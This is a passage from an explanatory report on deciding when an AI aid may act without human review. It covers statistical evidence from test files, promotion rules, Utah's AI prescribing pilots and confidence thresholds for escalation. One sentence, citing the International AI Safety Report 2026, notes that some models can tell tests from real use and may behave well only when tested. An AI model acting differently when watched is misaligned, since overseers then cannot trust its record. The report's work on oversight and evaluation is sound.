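Finding a weak group can take much less evidence than ruling one out. Zhou and colleagues describe an auditor who chooses each test case based on the earlier results, pursuing whichever group looks worst. Such an audit, using a betting score like the one above, sometimes reached a sound conclusion after as few as 20 cases. But finding nothing is reassuring only if the search would have found a weak group had there been one. The cases also can't be used to estimate the aid's average error rate, because the auditor picked them for being difficult.

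An aid may have kinds of weakness that nobody thought to look for. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) builds on a method for estimating the chance that the next animal a naturalist sees belongs to a new species. The classic version divides the number of species seen exactly once by the total number of animals seen. Suppose an analyst sorts the aid's errors in 1,000 files by cause and finds ambiguous dates six times, old addresses three times, and two other causes once each. The estimated chance that the next file contains a new kind of error is 2 / 1,000, or about two such files a month if the aid handles 1,000 files a month.

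Li and colleagues turn this into an upper limit that stays valid however often the tester checks it, and they tried it on records of real coding agents. The basic method assumes that later cases resemble the test cases. It also needs someone who can recognise a failure, because mistakes the adjudicator misses aren't counted.

### Errors too rare to count

Swapping the day and the month is a small, frequent error, so a few hundred files are enough to measure how often it happens. But if the aid approves tables that block a fire exit once in 10,000 renewals, a three-month shadow run has only about a 26% chance of including at least one case. Ruling out that rate takes 30,000 files without this error. If the supplier updates the model every few months, the office will never collect that many for any one version.

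Constructed tests can establish a low limit on the rate of the grave error with fewer files than live tests need. That rate is the share of applications that would block an exit multiplied by the share of those that the aid misses. Suppose fire inspectors' records show that one application in 500 would block an exit. The office builds 299 varied files with blocked exits, and the aid catches them all, so it probably misses fewer than 1% of such cases. The grave error then happens less than once in 50,000 renewals (500 × 100). Establishing the same limit would take about 150,000 live files.

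This depends on how closely the constructed files resemble real applications. If they all show the exit clearly on the plan but real applicants leave it out, the 1% does not apply to real applications. The office must also have thought to test for fire exits. If the office multiplies two upper limits, the result is more pessimistic than either, a problem that *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* raises about combining rule-of-three estimates.

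Where tests can't settle the matter, the office can look at what would happen after a mistake. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) sorted 695 documented incidents with deployed agents into 12 kinds of failure. Every kind occurred at both of the levels of autonomy it compared, but the failures differed in their form, how far they spread and whether anyone could undo them. These differences depended on how the organisation had set the agent up as well as on the model. A collection of incidents can't show how often failures happen, but it does support efforts to limit them. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a review of agents that run computer networks, reaches a similar view by argument rather than measurement. It describes the main problems as wasted time and bad advice at low autonomy, and unsafe changes and slow reversals at high autonomy.

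The permit office can therefore justify a step up with weaker evidence if a wrong approval is easy to reverse and can't do much damage before then. It could hold approvals for a day before sending them, cap the number the aid may issue between checks, and use a simple program to send an officer any plan with a nearby exit. These measures have to work when the aid fails, so the office should test them too.

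Some actions should never become automatic, however good the AI's record is. Taneja and Weber's scheme permanently excludes 13 of 33 classes of action, including destructive commands and changes to who has access, because a clean record doesn't make an unrecoverable action recoverable.

### Will the record hold?

All these calculations describe the cases the office sampled and the version of the aid that answered them. Using the results to predict next year's errors assumes that the cases and the aid will stay much the same.

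*Assured autonomy* (2025) warns that deployed systems drift as the data change and that correlated failures emerge at scale. The rule of three assumes that errors are independent, but an aid's errors often aren't. If an insurer that covers 300 of the month's applicants switches to a date format that the aid misreads, the office could get 300 wrong answers in a month after a year of good ones. The Toronto kidney model failed similarly when the image format changed. For the same reason, 250 files from three insurers are weaker evidence than 250 files from 50 insurers.

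Updates also change the aid. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of a mammography model. The older version gave its highest risk score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, and the newer one to 93.5%. For interval cancers, the figures were almost the same, at 45.0% and 44.5%. This update was probably an improvement, but the office couldn't have used the old version's record to predict how large the improvement would be or which cancers it would affect. After an update, the office should at least rerun its fixed test files and constructed cases, and restart the count if many answers change.

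Removing the supervisor also changes the aid's working conditions. Taneja and Weber point out that a record of approved actions measures the failure rate under review, but the user needs to know the rate without review. They know of no way to work that out from the record alone. Reviewers who defer to the aid inflate its record, and even diligent officers make its work easier by ringing applicants about missing pages and returning muddled forms before the aid reads them. Once they stop, the aid gets those forms. A shadow run on unedited files avoids this problem, as does retrospective review, where the aid acts before an officer touches the file. The office should therefore judge the step to sampled review mainly on the aid's record under retrospective review, with planted errors to show how well the officers were checking.

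The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that some models can tell a test from real use, so good behaviour in a test may not carry over.

The record is still useful. An aid that did badly in shadow will probably do badly when it acts, and one that did well has at least shown that it can do the job. But the limit of 1.2% applies to the test conditions, and the office needs to monitor after promotion whether those conditions still hold.

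### The objection that people face no such test

It may seem unfair, and bad for applicants, to require software to handle 299 files without error when no new permit officer has to do the same. The office interviews and trains her, has a colleague read her first few dozen decisions, and then lets her sign letters.

The objection is right that the standard can be set too high. If the office insists on proof that the aid errs less than once in 10,000 files, its officers will go on making about 41 mistakes in every 1,000 files for years while it waits. A non-inferiority test against the officers is fairer, and it usefully requires the office to measure its own staff's performance.

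The comparison with a new officer is weaker as an argument for accepting less evidence. An officer who decides 200 files a month and gets 10% wrong makes 20 mistakes, and her colleagues may notice. An aid that decides all 1,000 of the office's monthly files at the same error rate makes 100, and no colleague is working on similar files who might notice. The office also knows much more about the officer before she starts. If she reads ten certificates correctly, it can safely assume that she can read an eleventh in a different typeface, and that she'll ask somebody if a file makes no sense. An aid can handle thousands of ordinary certificates and then fail on one that any person would find easy, so ten correct answers from it support a much narrower conclusion.

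Some people face such tests too. Airports score screeners on planted images, and trainee air traffic controllers must pass simulator exams. In both jobs, a rare mistake can kill people, and employers found they couldn't judge competence from everyday work.

Testing the aid also takes far less work than testing a person. The aid can answer 2,000 old files overnight without getting tired or remembering them, whereas an officer would need 400 hours. Most of the work is in establishing the correct answers, but the office can then reuse the files to test every later version of the aid and to train its recruits.

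## Raising autonomy in stages in Utah's prescribing pilots

Once the permit office has evidence about its aid, somebody has to turn that evidence into a permission. A promotion rule settles in advance how this will happen. It has four parts: the scope (which cases it covers), the evidence the aid must produce, the authoriser who signs, and the next stage. The office might write:

- Scope: approvals for pavement tables where nothing has changed since last year.
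- Evidence: 299 files of this kind without a wrongful approval, all answered by the version of the aid now in use.
- Authoriser: the head of licensing, on a written report from the analyst.
- Next stage: retrospective review, within two working days.

Without a scope, an aid with a good record on cafés could also decide cases about Christmas-market stalls. Without an authoriser, the aid would move up a stage as soon as the counter reached 299, even if an officer had heard that morning that a large insurer was changing its certificates.

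### The Digital Apprentice

*The Digital Apprentice* turns most of this into a formula. Weber and Taneja, who also wrote *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, point out that scales of autonomy usually describe the levels but not what should move a system from one to the next. In their framework, an agent holds its autonomy separately for each skill, so the permit office's aid could act alone on insurance dates while still only drafting answers about street plans. Each skill is at one of four levels:

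- Observe only: the agent studies how people do the work and produces nothing.
- Sandbox: it writes drafts in isolation, and a person reviews all of them.
- Draft: it produces work for actual use, and a person approves each piece before it has any outside effect.
- Autonomous: it acts, and a person steps in only for exceptions.

The first step up needs only a person's authorisation after a period of observation. After that, a skill moves up when:

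C1 and C2 and (no scorer, or Q1) and H = 1

C1 and C2 use the correction rate, the share of outputs in a block that a person had to correct. C1 requires the rate in the latest block to be lower than it was three blocks earlier, and C2 requires the latest rate to be no higher than a set limit. Q1 requires a set share of the outputs to reach a set quality score, and it applies only if the organisation has a validated way of scoring quality. H is 1 if a person has recorded an authorisation and 0 if not.

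Suppose the permit office uses blocks of 100 renewals, has no scorer and sets the limit at 5%. Officers correct nine answers in the first block, then seven, six and four in the next three. C1 holds because 4% is lower than 9%, and C2 holds because 4% is within the limit. The aid still gains no autonomy until the head of licensing signs.

The permit office could drop C1 and lose little. C1 would never let a flawless aid move up, because if officers corrected nothing in the first block, no later block could have a lower correction rate. C1 also suits a frozen aid badly, because a falling correction rate can't mean that such an aid has improved. It makes more sense for the agents Weber and Taneja have in mind, which look up past corrections while they work and so can improve, but then the blocks describe an agent that keeps changing.

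Weber and Taneja acknowledge that a low correction rate may mean the reviewer has stopped checking. They recommend periodic seeded checks, the planted errors described earlier, but the formula doesn't include the results. The office could add a requirement, for example that officers must have caught at least 70% of planted errors during the same block.

The system automatically demotes a skill if the correction rate passes a higher limit or the inputs look too unfamiliar. To be promoted again, the skill must meet the whole formula and receive a new authorisation.

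The promotion rule is untested. Weber and Taneja ran a small demonstration, with 40 to 60 prompts in each condition, in which one language model answered in the manner of a particular professional and another scored the answers from 0 to 1 before any person had checked them. Organising the professional's material into structured guidance raised the average score from 0.717 to 0.957. When the requests moved to a new topic, the average fell to 0.930, and a different way of generating answers restored it. This is some evidence that the system can detect and repair a drop in measured quality, but no skill moved up or down during the demonstration, so it doesn't show whether the formula promotes the right agents.

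### Utah's waiver for Doctronic

Utah has used promotion rules with real patients. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (the AI office), which the legislature created in 2024, can agree with the relevant regulator to waive a rule for one company for a limited time. In January 2026 the state announced the first such agreement for prescribing, with Doctronic, whose AI health assistant would renew prescriptions for chronic conditions (Utah Department of Commerce, *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, 2026).

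The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. It is still called a draft, but the parties signed it in October 2025. For 12 months, the state's licensing division agrees not to act against Doctronic for letting its AI authorise prescription renewals. It also agrees not to discipline a clinician merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal the AI handled. Patients who are harmed can still sue. Federal law is a separate obstacle, but the Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

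A patient first proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or its label. The AI compares the photo with prescription records in the Surescripts network and sends the case to a physician if it finds a newer prescription with a different dose. It then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and changes in her health. If her answers fit the clinical guidelines, it recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days; otherwise, it escalates the case. It is not allowed to start a new medicine or change a dose.

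The list of permitted medicines has about 190 entries, including blood-pressure pills, antidepressants and contraceptives. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) says the list excludes controlled substances, injectables and short courses of antibiotics, and Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Refill Formulary* names ADHD drugs as another exclusion. The memorandum also says the list excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. But it proposes laboratory tests for patients taking several drugs that were on the list, including the blood thinner apixaban and the diuretic chlorthalidone, so the original exclusions were less complete than that description suggests.

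The agreement sets out three phases, which match three of the permit office's stages:

1. Prior approval: a physician reviews every AI decision for the first 250 patients before the prescription goes to the pharmacy.
2. Retrospective review: physicians review every decision for the next 1,000 patients afterwards.
3. Sampled review: physicians review 5% to 10% of renewals each month, with a quarterly analysis of escalated cases and an annual review of the whole system.

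No shadow run precedes these phases. Doctronic's proposal relies on its own team's study of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which the AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. Diagnosing and treating urgent-care patients is a different job from deciding whether a woman who has taken the same blood-pressure pill for six years should have another 90 days of it. The first evidence about renewals therefore came from phase one, when physicians could already see what the AI recommended.

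The agreement also sets no pass mark for any of the three measures it lists for phase one: the share of requests the AI approves, how often physicians agree with it, and how often the prescription reaches the pharmacy successfully. It therefore specifies how many cases the AI must handle but not how well it must handle them. The approval rate is particularly unhelpful without a target, since a higher rate could mean that the AI is serving more patients or that it is missing more problems.

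### What the first 250 counts

In January, Fortune (2026) reported that a doctor would review the first 250 renewals in each category of medication, but the 250 in the signed agreement refers to patients, with no division into categories.

The rule has since changed. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the pilot used to advance after 250 prescriptions in total, though the signed text provides for something slightly different. Each medication group now advances separately, after 250 prescriptions within that group. Moving to phase two also requires the office's approval.

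These counts can differ a lot. If every patient renewed three medicines, 250 prescriptions would come from only 84 patients. If the groups are the classes in the agreement's list of medicines, there are at least nine, and physicians would have to review at least 2,250 prescriptions before every group could advance.

The new rule is better because a good record on heartburn tablets no longer counts towards antidepressants. But the drug classes may still be too broad. One class contains both aspirin and apixaban, which can cause dangerous bleeding. The 250 renewals could come mostly from people taking aspirin and provide little evidence about apixaban. Even 250 renewals of one drug without an error would only rule out error rates above about 1.2%.

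Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes phase two as a check of 10% of cases, but under the signed agreement physicians review every decision in that phase and move to sampling only in phase three.

### The first five months of results

In May 2026, the state published results from the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommendations to renew, and in the other 9% they wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. They considered 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% overly cautious.

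Applied to 1,000 requests, those percentages give this table:

| | Physician would renew | Physician wants more information | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI recommends renewal | 655 | 65 | 720 |
| AI escalates | 87 | 193 | 280 |
| Total | 742 | 258 | 1,000 |

The AI and the physicians agreed on 655 + 193 = 848 requests, or about 85%. Agreement expected by chance is 0.72 × 0.742 + 0.28 × 0.258 = 0.606, so kappa is (0.848 − 0.606) / (1 − 0.606), or about 0.61. These figures assume that physicians reviewed every case and would have renewed whenever they called an escalation overly cautious. An AI that always recommended renewal would have agreed with physicians on 74% of requests.

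The second column matters most for safety. Physicians wanted more information in 258 cases, and the AI would have renewed 65 of those, or about one in four. A physician can stop those renewals in phase one, but in phase two they would reach the pharmacy before anyone reviewed them.

Some of the 65 disputed renewals may have been appropriate. A second physician reviewed the cases in which the first wanted more information, and Fierce Healthcare reports that at least one of the two accepted the renewal in 97% of all the cases where the AI had recommended it. Scaled to the table, that means the second physician sided with the AI in about 43 of the 65 disputes. But rechecking only the disagreements, a method called discrepant resolution, can only raise the AI's score. Settling them by coin toss would have raised it from 91% to about 95.5%.

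The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, makes the stronger claim that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other. That would be a good result, but the slides give no figures, and second opinions on only the disputed cases can't establish it.

#### Who did the reviewing?

Doctronic's own physicians made the judgments. Their employer wants the pilot to advance and could reach phase two sooner if they agreed with its product, though this doesn't make their judgments wrong.

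The physicians also appear to have seen the AI's answer before making their own judgment. The pilot agreement has a physician review each "AI-generated renewal decision", and none of the published accounts mentions hiding the recommendation, so the physicians may sometimes have deferred to the AI. They also judged each renewal on information that the AI had gathered. If a patient on a blood thinner has had a fall and the AI never asks about falls, the physician reads a reassuring summary and agrees. This was less of a risk for escalated patients, who got a telehealth appointment with a person, according to the state's data sheet as quoted by Human Progress.

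All these percentages would be easier to judge if we knew the number of cases, but Fierce Healthcare reports only that the sample was small, and TechTarget gives no count. If there were 100 requests, and therefore 72 recommendations to renew, the 95% confidence interval around the 91% would be about 82% to 96%. With 1,000 requests, it would be about 89% to 93%.

After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported that the office had received no reports of serious safety incidents from the company or the public. Doctronic had rated the disputed cases on a published scale of medical risk, and rated none above "minor-to-moderate". An outside team that tried to misuse the system had found possible weaknesses, though the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office did not yet have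 robust evidence of benefits.

This record is encouraging evidence of how well the AI and its physicians work together, but it is weaker evidence about the AI alone, because the physicians could stop any bad renewal they noticed.

The results may also soon be out of date. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, in response to the overly cautious escalations. That might help patients, since 87 in 1,000 had to wait for an appointment that the physician thought unnecessary. But the change would probably also lead the AI to approve some of the 193 cases that it was right to escalate. Doctronic should then have to show again how often physicians agree with the AI.

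### The medical board's objection

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately. It had learned of the agreement only after patients could use the system. It argued that each renewal is an occasion to adjust the dose, look for side effects and interactions, and check whether the drug still works. A patient who keeps renewing without that assessment may stay on an outdated treatment for years.

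The state refused the next day, in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). It said that several medical professionals had vetted the pilot before launch, that the board's role was advisory, and that the pilot was already safe because a physician reviewed every renewal. It also invited the board to examine the data and help assess future proposals.

The reply reasonably answers the objection for phase one, provided that the physicians review carefully, but not for phases two and three, in which their review comes too late to stop a renewal or doesn't happen at all. The board and the state were partly arguing about different stages of the same pilot.

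The state did more in response than its letter suggests. In its memorandum of 6 May, the AI office considered whether Doctronic should have to see a patient's medical record before renewing any prescription. For example, a woman with diabetes might collect her metformin every month even though her kidneys have deteriorated since her last prescription. Surescripts would show that she collects the tablets, but the blood test showing that the dose is now unsafe would be in her medical record.

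The office chose to encourage patients to give access to their record or accept a free telehealth appointment, but let them decline both. It had also considered requiring one of the two, or changing nothing. Its main argument was that other ways to get a refill also lack full records. Utah pharmacists may already supply an emergency refill of many medicines without the prescriber's approval, and busy clinics often renew prescriptions with little individual review. A strict requirement would also exclude many of the patients the pilot was meant to help, since by one estimate 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider.

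The memorandum acknowledges the weakness in this comparison. A pharmacist may know the customer and can talk to her in person, and past results matter most in long-term illness. The office also justified its choice on the grounds that a physician reviews every renewal in phase one, the same reason the state gave for refusing to suspend the pilot. That reason will no longer apply in phase two, so the office should reconsider its choice before approving that phase.

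The office proposed stricter conditions for some drugs. Before each renewal of apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel, the AI would have to ask about signs of bleeding, new painkillers and planned operations, and any "yes" would send the case to a physician. These patients would also need to see a physician at about 90 days. Flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and butalbital, an ingredient in some headache medicines, have since come off the list. These changes greatly improve the part of the rule on scope. They also suggest that the board had a point about consultation, since the office made several of the changes after members of the medical and pharmacy boards raised concerns in public.

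### Liability and scope creep

Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, noted in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) that evidence from before the launch was limited, that nobody had planned an independent evaluation, and that Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability for its system's errors. She also warned that patients could lose a prompt to see a doctor, because physicians use expiring prescriptions to bring people in for check-ups.

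The AI office came to share her concern about liability. Its memorandum quotes a clause in which Doctronic asserted that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", and another that capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office proposed deleting the first clause and exempting the pilot's renewals from the second. It now reports that its agreements forbid companies from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm and require them to carry insurance or set money aside for the AI's mistakes. A physician's name still goes on every prescription. In phase three, that physician could be responsible for hundreds of renewals she has never read, much like the permit officer who takes the blame for a letter the aid wrote.

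Mello is concerned about scope creep, which TechTarget summarises as a vendor making significant changes to a tool that people have already accepted, without the scrutiny it had at first. This is a realistic worry with Doctronic, whose founders told Fortune that they hoped to move on to new prescriptions, such as antibiotics, and told Fierce Healthcare that they would like to add injectable drugs. The director of the AI office can amend the pilot's proposal in writing after consulting the licensing division. The published amendments have so far made the pilot stricter, but the procedure doesn't require later ones to do so. A promotion rule can help if it treats a new kind of drug as a new scope, which starts again from the first stage.

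In its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026), the consumer group Public Citizen objects to the design itself because human review goes from continuous to episodic. That happens in every scheme in which an aid earns autonomy, so the objection can't settle whether this one is a good idea. How strong the objection is depends on how good the evidence is when review becomes less frequent. The evidence from phase one alone would be a weak basis for that step.

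An independent evaluation could improve it. The AI office had commissioned one by August, which answers one of Mello's criticisms. She now appears on the state's list of healthcare AI advisers. The evaluators would help most by having outside physicians decide a random sample of requests, including ones everybody agreed on, without seeing the AI's recommendation. The physicians should also talk to some of the patients themselves.

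The pilot has advanced much more slowly than its critics feared. In October 2026, Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), a Hungarian press report, still described a physician approving every renewal. Doctronic's website advertises authority to renew prescriptions "without a physician in the loop", which later phases would allow but patients were not yet getting. The agreement's first 12 months end in October 2026, and the AI office has said any extension needs a new decision.

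### The Nolla acne pilot

Under one of Utah's newer agreements, Nolla Health began a pilot on 5 October 2026 in which an AI system issues first prescriptions for acne. The contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), is with Nolla's parent company, Magic Health, and lasts 12 months from the day the service becomes available.

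A patient fills in a medical questionnaire and photographs her face. The AI scores the acne and chooses a treatment. This is harder than renewing a prescription, because no clinician has diagnosed the patient or chosen the drug beforehand. But the drugs are much safer. Nolla may prescribe only eight medicines, all applied to the skin, and only to adults with mild or moderate acne. It must not prescribe for anyone who is pregnant or breastfeeding, among other exclusions the state calls hard stops. Zach Boyd, who directs the AI office, told KPCW that acne was common and comparatively low-risk (*Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes*, 2026).

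| | Doctronic | Nolla |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Renewals of about 190 medicines | First prescriptions of eight acne medicines |
| Prior approval | First 250 prescriptions in each medication group | First 100 patients |
| Retrospective review | Next 1,000 patients | Next 400 patients, weekly |
| Sampled review | 5–10% a month | At least 10% a month |
| Pass mark for the first step | None in the signed agreement | At least 95% agreement and no missed hard stops |
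| Authoriser | The AI office | The AI office, after the company applies |
| Reviewers in the first stage | Doctronic's physicians | Two independent physicians for each prescription |

HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) gives the patient numbers for Nolla, and the AI office's *Frequently Asked Questions* is the source for the pass mark and the second physician. The two don't fully match, because the office wants the results to hold "across hundreds of cases", which 100 patients could supply only if they had several prescriptions each. In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, Nolla's medical adviser puts the second stage at about 500 patients rather than 400.

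Nolla's rule is better than Doctronic's original one because everybody knew the standard in advance and the company can fail it. If physicians agree with only 90 of the first 100 prescriptions, Nolla stays at the prior-approval stage. Nolla was also the first company to meet with the medical board before getting permission, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews.

Meeting the pass mark is still fairly weak evidence. Agreement on 95 of 100 prescriptions is compatible with a true agreement rate as low as 89%. If most patients with mild acne would get the same cream anyway, an AI that always prescribed that cream might also pass. The requirement for no missed hard stops protects against the worst errors only if enough hard stops come up. If ten of the first 100 patients had a hard stop and the AI caught them all, it could still miss a quarter of them in the long run. The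 state could ask for tests on a few hundred invented patients with hard stops, which would cost little and put nobody at risk.

The evidence would be much stronger if each of the two physicians chose a treatment before seeing the AI's choice. The state would then know how often physicians agree with one another about acne, and whether the 95% standard is demanding or impossible to meet. But the office describes the physicians as reviewing and approving the AI's prescriptions, so they probably see its choice first and may both defer to it, even if they work independently of each other.

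Nolla claims that its system agreed with doctors in more than 96% of cases in internal tests, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State*. Its medical adviser told KSL that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases. Both figures come from the company, and results in the live pilot may differ because patients take their own photographs at home and may leave things out of the questionnaire.

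The rule also automatically reduces the AI's autonomy after a serious problem, which Doctronic's signed agreement does not do. Nolla must report a severe adverse event, a data breach or a critical failure within 24 hours, and the report pauses the AI's independent work and returns every prescription to prior approval. John Whyte, the head of the American Medical Association, doubts that AI tools practising alone can meet the high standards they should face, HealthDay reports. The pilot can test that view at low risk with acne creams, since their likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. Success with creams would be little evidence about whether the same company should prescribe pills.

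### Utah's other pilots

The state has three more pilots with a similar structure. Legion Health and August AI renew existing prescriptions, as Doctronic does. August AI's system also screens patients for suicidal thoughts, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). Expect Fitness uses AI to write exercise plans for women with pelvic floor problems, and physical therapists review the plans at first. August AI and Expect Fitness need written approval before they reduce human oversight.

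In October the state also signed agreements with two large health systems, Intermountain Health and University of Utah Health, which will test AI tools and report their findings. These tests could produce better evidence than the company pilots, because a hospital already has its patients' records and can see who comes back ill. A hospital could also run a system in shadow first, which none of the published rules for the company pilots requires.

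The AI office may soon have many more promotion decisions to make. It mentioned about 40 new proposals in its slides for the medical board. If each system is considered for promotion after a few hundred cases, some weak ones will pass by luck. The state could reduce that risk by requiring more cases for riskier drugs and publishing the number of cases behind every percentage.

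## Which cases the aid decides alone, and when it loses that right

Doctronic's AI escalated more than a quarter of its renewal requests in Utah to a physician, so two patients taking the same drug could get very different amounts of human attention. The permit office can base its whole scheme on a similar division, deciding which renewals it can safely leave to the aid and giving officers the rest, rather than judging whether the aid should act alone in general.

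The office first sorts cases by written categories. It might reserve refusals, foreign insurance certificates and Christmas-market stalls for officers, because mistakes there do more harm or because the aid has answered too few of them. A simple program can apply such a rule without relying on the aid's judgment of itself. But files in the same category can differ in difficulty. An ordinary café's file may be trivial or may contain a smudged certificate, and the office needs a confidence score to tell which.

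### Setting a confidence threshold

A confidence score ranks the aid's answers by how likely they are to be right. Some models calculate a probability for each answer. With a language model, the office can submit the same file ten times and count how often it gets the same answer, or train a second model to predict the first one's mistakes. In TechTarget's *Humans and AI*, Jesse McCrosky of the consulting firm Egen describes building a confidence model for a client that needed to process bank and tax statements, so that people could handle the documents with low confidence scores.

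The aid decides every file that scores above a threshold and escalates the others. Suppose an adjudicator has worked out the correct answers to a month of shadow-run files, and the aid got 50 of the 1,000 wrong:

| Threshold | Files the aid decides | Its mistakes on them | Error rate | Files left for officers | Officer hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 50 | 5.0% | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 900 | 22 | 2.4% | 100 | 20 |
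| 90% | 750 | 8 | 1.1% | 250 | 50 |
| 95% | 600 | 3 | 0.5% | 400 | 80 |
| 99% | 300 | 1 | 0.3% | 700 | 140 |

The aid's coverage is the share of files it decides. Raising the threshold from 80% to 90% cuts coverage from 90% to 75%, which adds 30 hours of work for officers, and the aid makes 14 fewer mistakes. Raising it from 95% to 99% adds 60 hours, and the aid makes only two fewer mistakes.

Applicants fare better under this division than with officers working alone only if the aid makes fewer mistakes than officers would on the 750 files it keeps, because officers would make the same mistakes on the 250 escalated files with or without the aid. If officers would get 20 of the 750 wrong, the office avoids 12 wrong decisions and saves 150 hours. The aid made 42 mistakes on the escalated files, so escalating them reduces mistakes only if officers make fewer than 42.

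Breast screening has the same trade-off. In a 2019 study, *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening*, researchers used an AI system to score 2,652 mammograms from 1 to 10 and assumed that radiologists would read only those above a cut-off. Raising the cut-off from 2 to 5 increased the reduction in reading from 17% to 47%, but it also increased the share of true-positive exams excluded from 1% to 7%. The right cut-off depends on how a clinic weighs a missed cancer against a radiologist's time.

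### Checking the score

A confidence threshold works only if the aid is right more often on files with higher scores. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) studies when a system should decline to act, and it bases its conditions on how confidence relates to the quality of the system's actions.

The score doesn't have to be an accurate probability, though. The "90%" in the table is only a label, and the office learns the real error rate by counting mistakes.

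The aid can give a wrong answer a high score, as the café owner's certificate shows. The print is clear, so the aid may read 03/11 as 11 March with a score of 98%. It makes this mistake because it has no information about which date convention the insurer uses. If most of the aid's mistakes are like this, raising the threshold mainly sends officers files that the aid would have got right. The analyst should therefore read the eight mistakes above the threshold and look for a common cause. If five involve dates that make sense either way round, a one-line rule that escalates such dates will help more than a higher threshold.

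The same score can also be more reliable for some applicants than for others. When the score is above 90%, the aid might be right about 99% of domestic certificates but only 85% of foreign ones. The office should draw up a separate table for each group it cares about, and separate tables for approvals and refusals. With only about 50 refusals a month, the refusal tables will take a long time to fill in, which is another reason to leave refusals with officers.

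### Guaranteeing an error limit

An office that tries several thresholds and keeps the best-looking one has the problem of repeated attempts again. Statisticians have methods that allow for this, including one that Geifman and El-Yaniv published for image classifiers in 2017. A simple version for the permit office, which wants to be 95% confident that the aid errs on at most 2% of the files it decides, would be:

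1. Take a random set of adjudicated files that nobody used to build the aid or its score.
2. Start at the strictest threshold and calculate the highest error rate that the results there can't rule out.
3. If that is below 2%, move to the next threshold down and repeat.
4. Stop at the first threshold that fails, and use the last one that passed.

The figures in the table give upper limits of 1.6% at the 99% threshold, 1.3% at 95%, 1.9% at 90% and 3.5% at 80%. The office would choose the 90% threshold. The limit is higher at 99% than at 95% because it is based on only 300 files.

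This procedure tests several thresholds but has at most a 5% chance of choosing one that breaks the limit. It can choose a threshold that breaks the limit only if the strictest such threshold passes its test, which happens at most 5% of the time.

The guarantee covers the average error rate, so the rate on foreign certificates can still be high. It also holds only if next month's files resemble the sample.

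### Learning to defer

A confidence threshold doesn't account for the officer's accuracy. If the threshold is above 85%, an aid that is 85% confident escalates the file even if officers get such files right only 75% of the time. Learning-to-defer methods compare the aid's chance of being right with the officer's. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) gives the ideal rule, which is to escalate a case when the expert is at least as likely as the model to be right about it.

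| File | Aid's chance of being right | Officer's chance | With a 90% threshold | With learning to defer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fee account in order | 99% | 96% | Aid | Aid |
| Smudged certificate, insurer can confirm | 70% | 98% | Officer | Officer |
| Crowded street plan | 85% | 75% | Officer | Aid |
| New owner, known to the officer | 93% | 99% | Aid | Officer |

The version that Mou and colleagues build on trains a single model with one output for each verdict and another for deferring to the expert. For each training file, the model receives the correct answer and the expert's decision. Training raises the output for the correct verdict, and raises the deferral output only when the expert was right. On a new file, the model gives the verdict with the highest output, or defers if the deferral output is highest. The permit office's shadow log would supply the officers' decisions, but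 the office would still need an adjudicator or the insurer to provide the correct answers.

The rule needs an adjustment when officer time is scarce or mistakes differ in severity. If a is the aid's chance of being right, h the officer's, L the harm of a mistake and t the cost of her time, the aid should keep the file when:

(1 − a) × L < (1 − h) × L + t

a > h − t / L

Suppose the officer is right 96% of the time and her 12 minutes count as 1 unit of harm. If a mistake does 25 units of harm, the aid may decide alone when it is at least 92% likely to be right. That threshold rises to 95.5% if a mistake does 200 units of harm.

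People's reliability varies too, so it needs checking as well as the aid's. Mou and colleagues cite a study in which 197 radiologists correctly cleared 83% of cancer-free mammograms in the early morning but only 72% in the late morning. Their system tracks whether an expert's recent decisions were right and defers to her less when her accuracy seems to be falling. It was more accurate than standard learning to defer in tests on photographs, chest X-rays and hate speech, although the experts in those tests were simulated. The permit office would struggle to use it, because the system needs feedback soon after each decision and an officer's mistake may surface months later or never.

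#### What the officers' queue looks like

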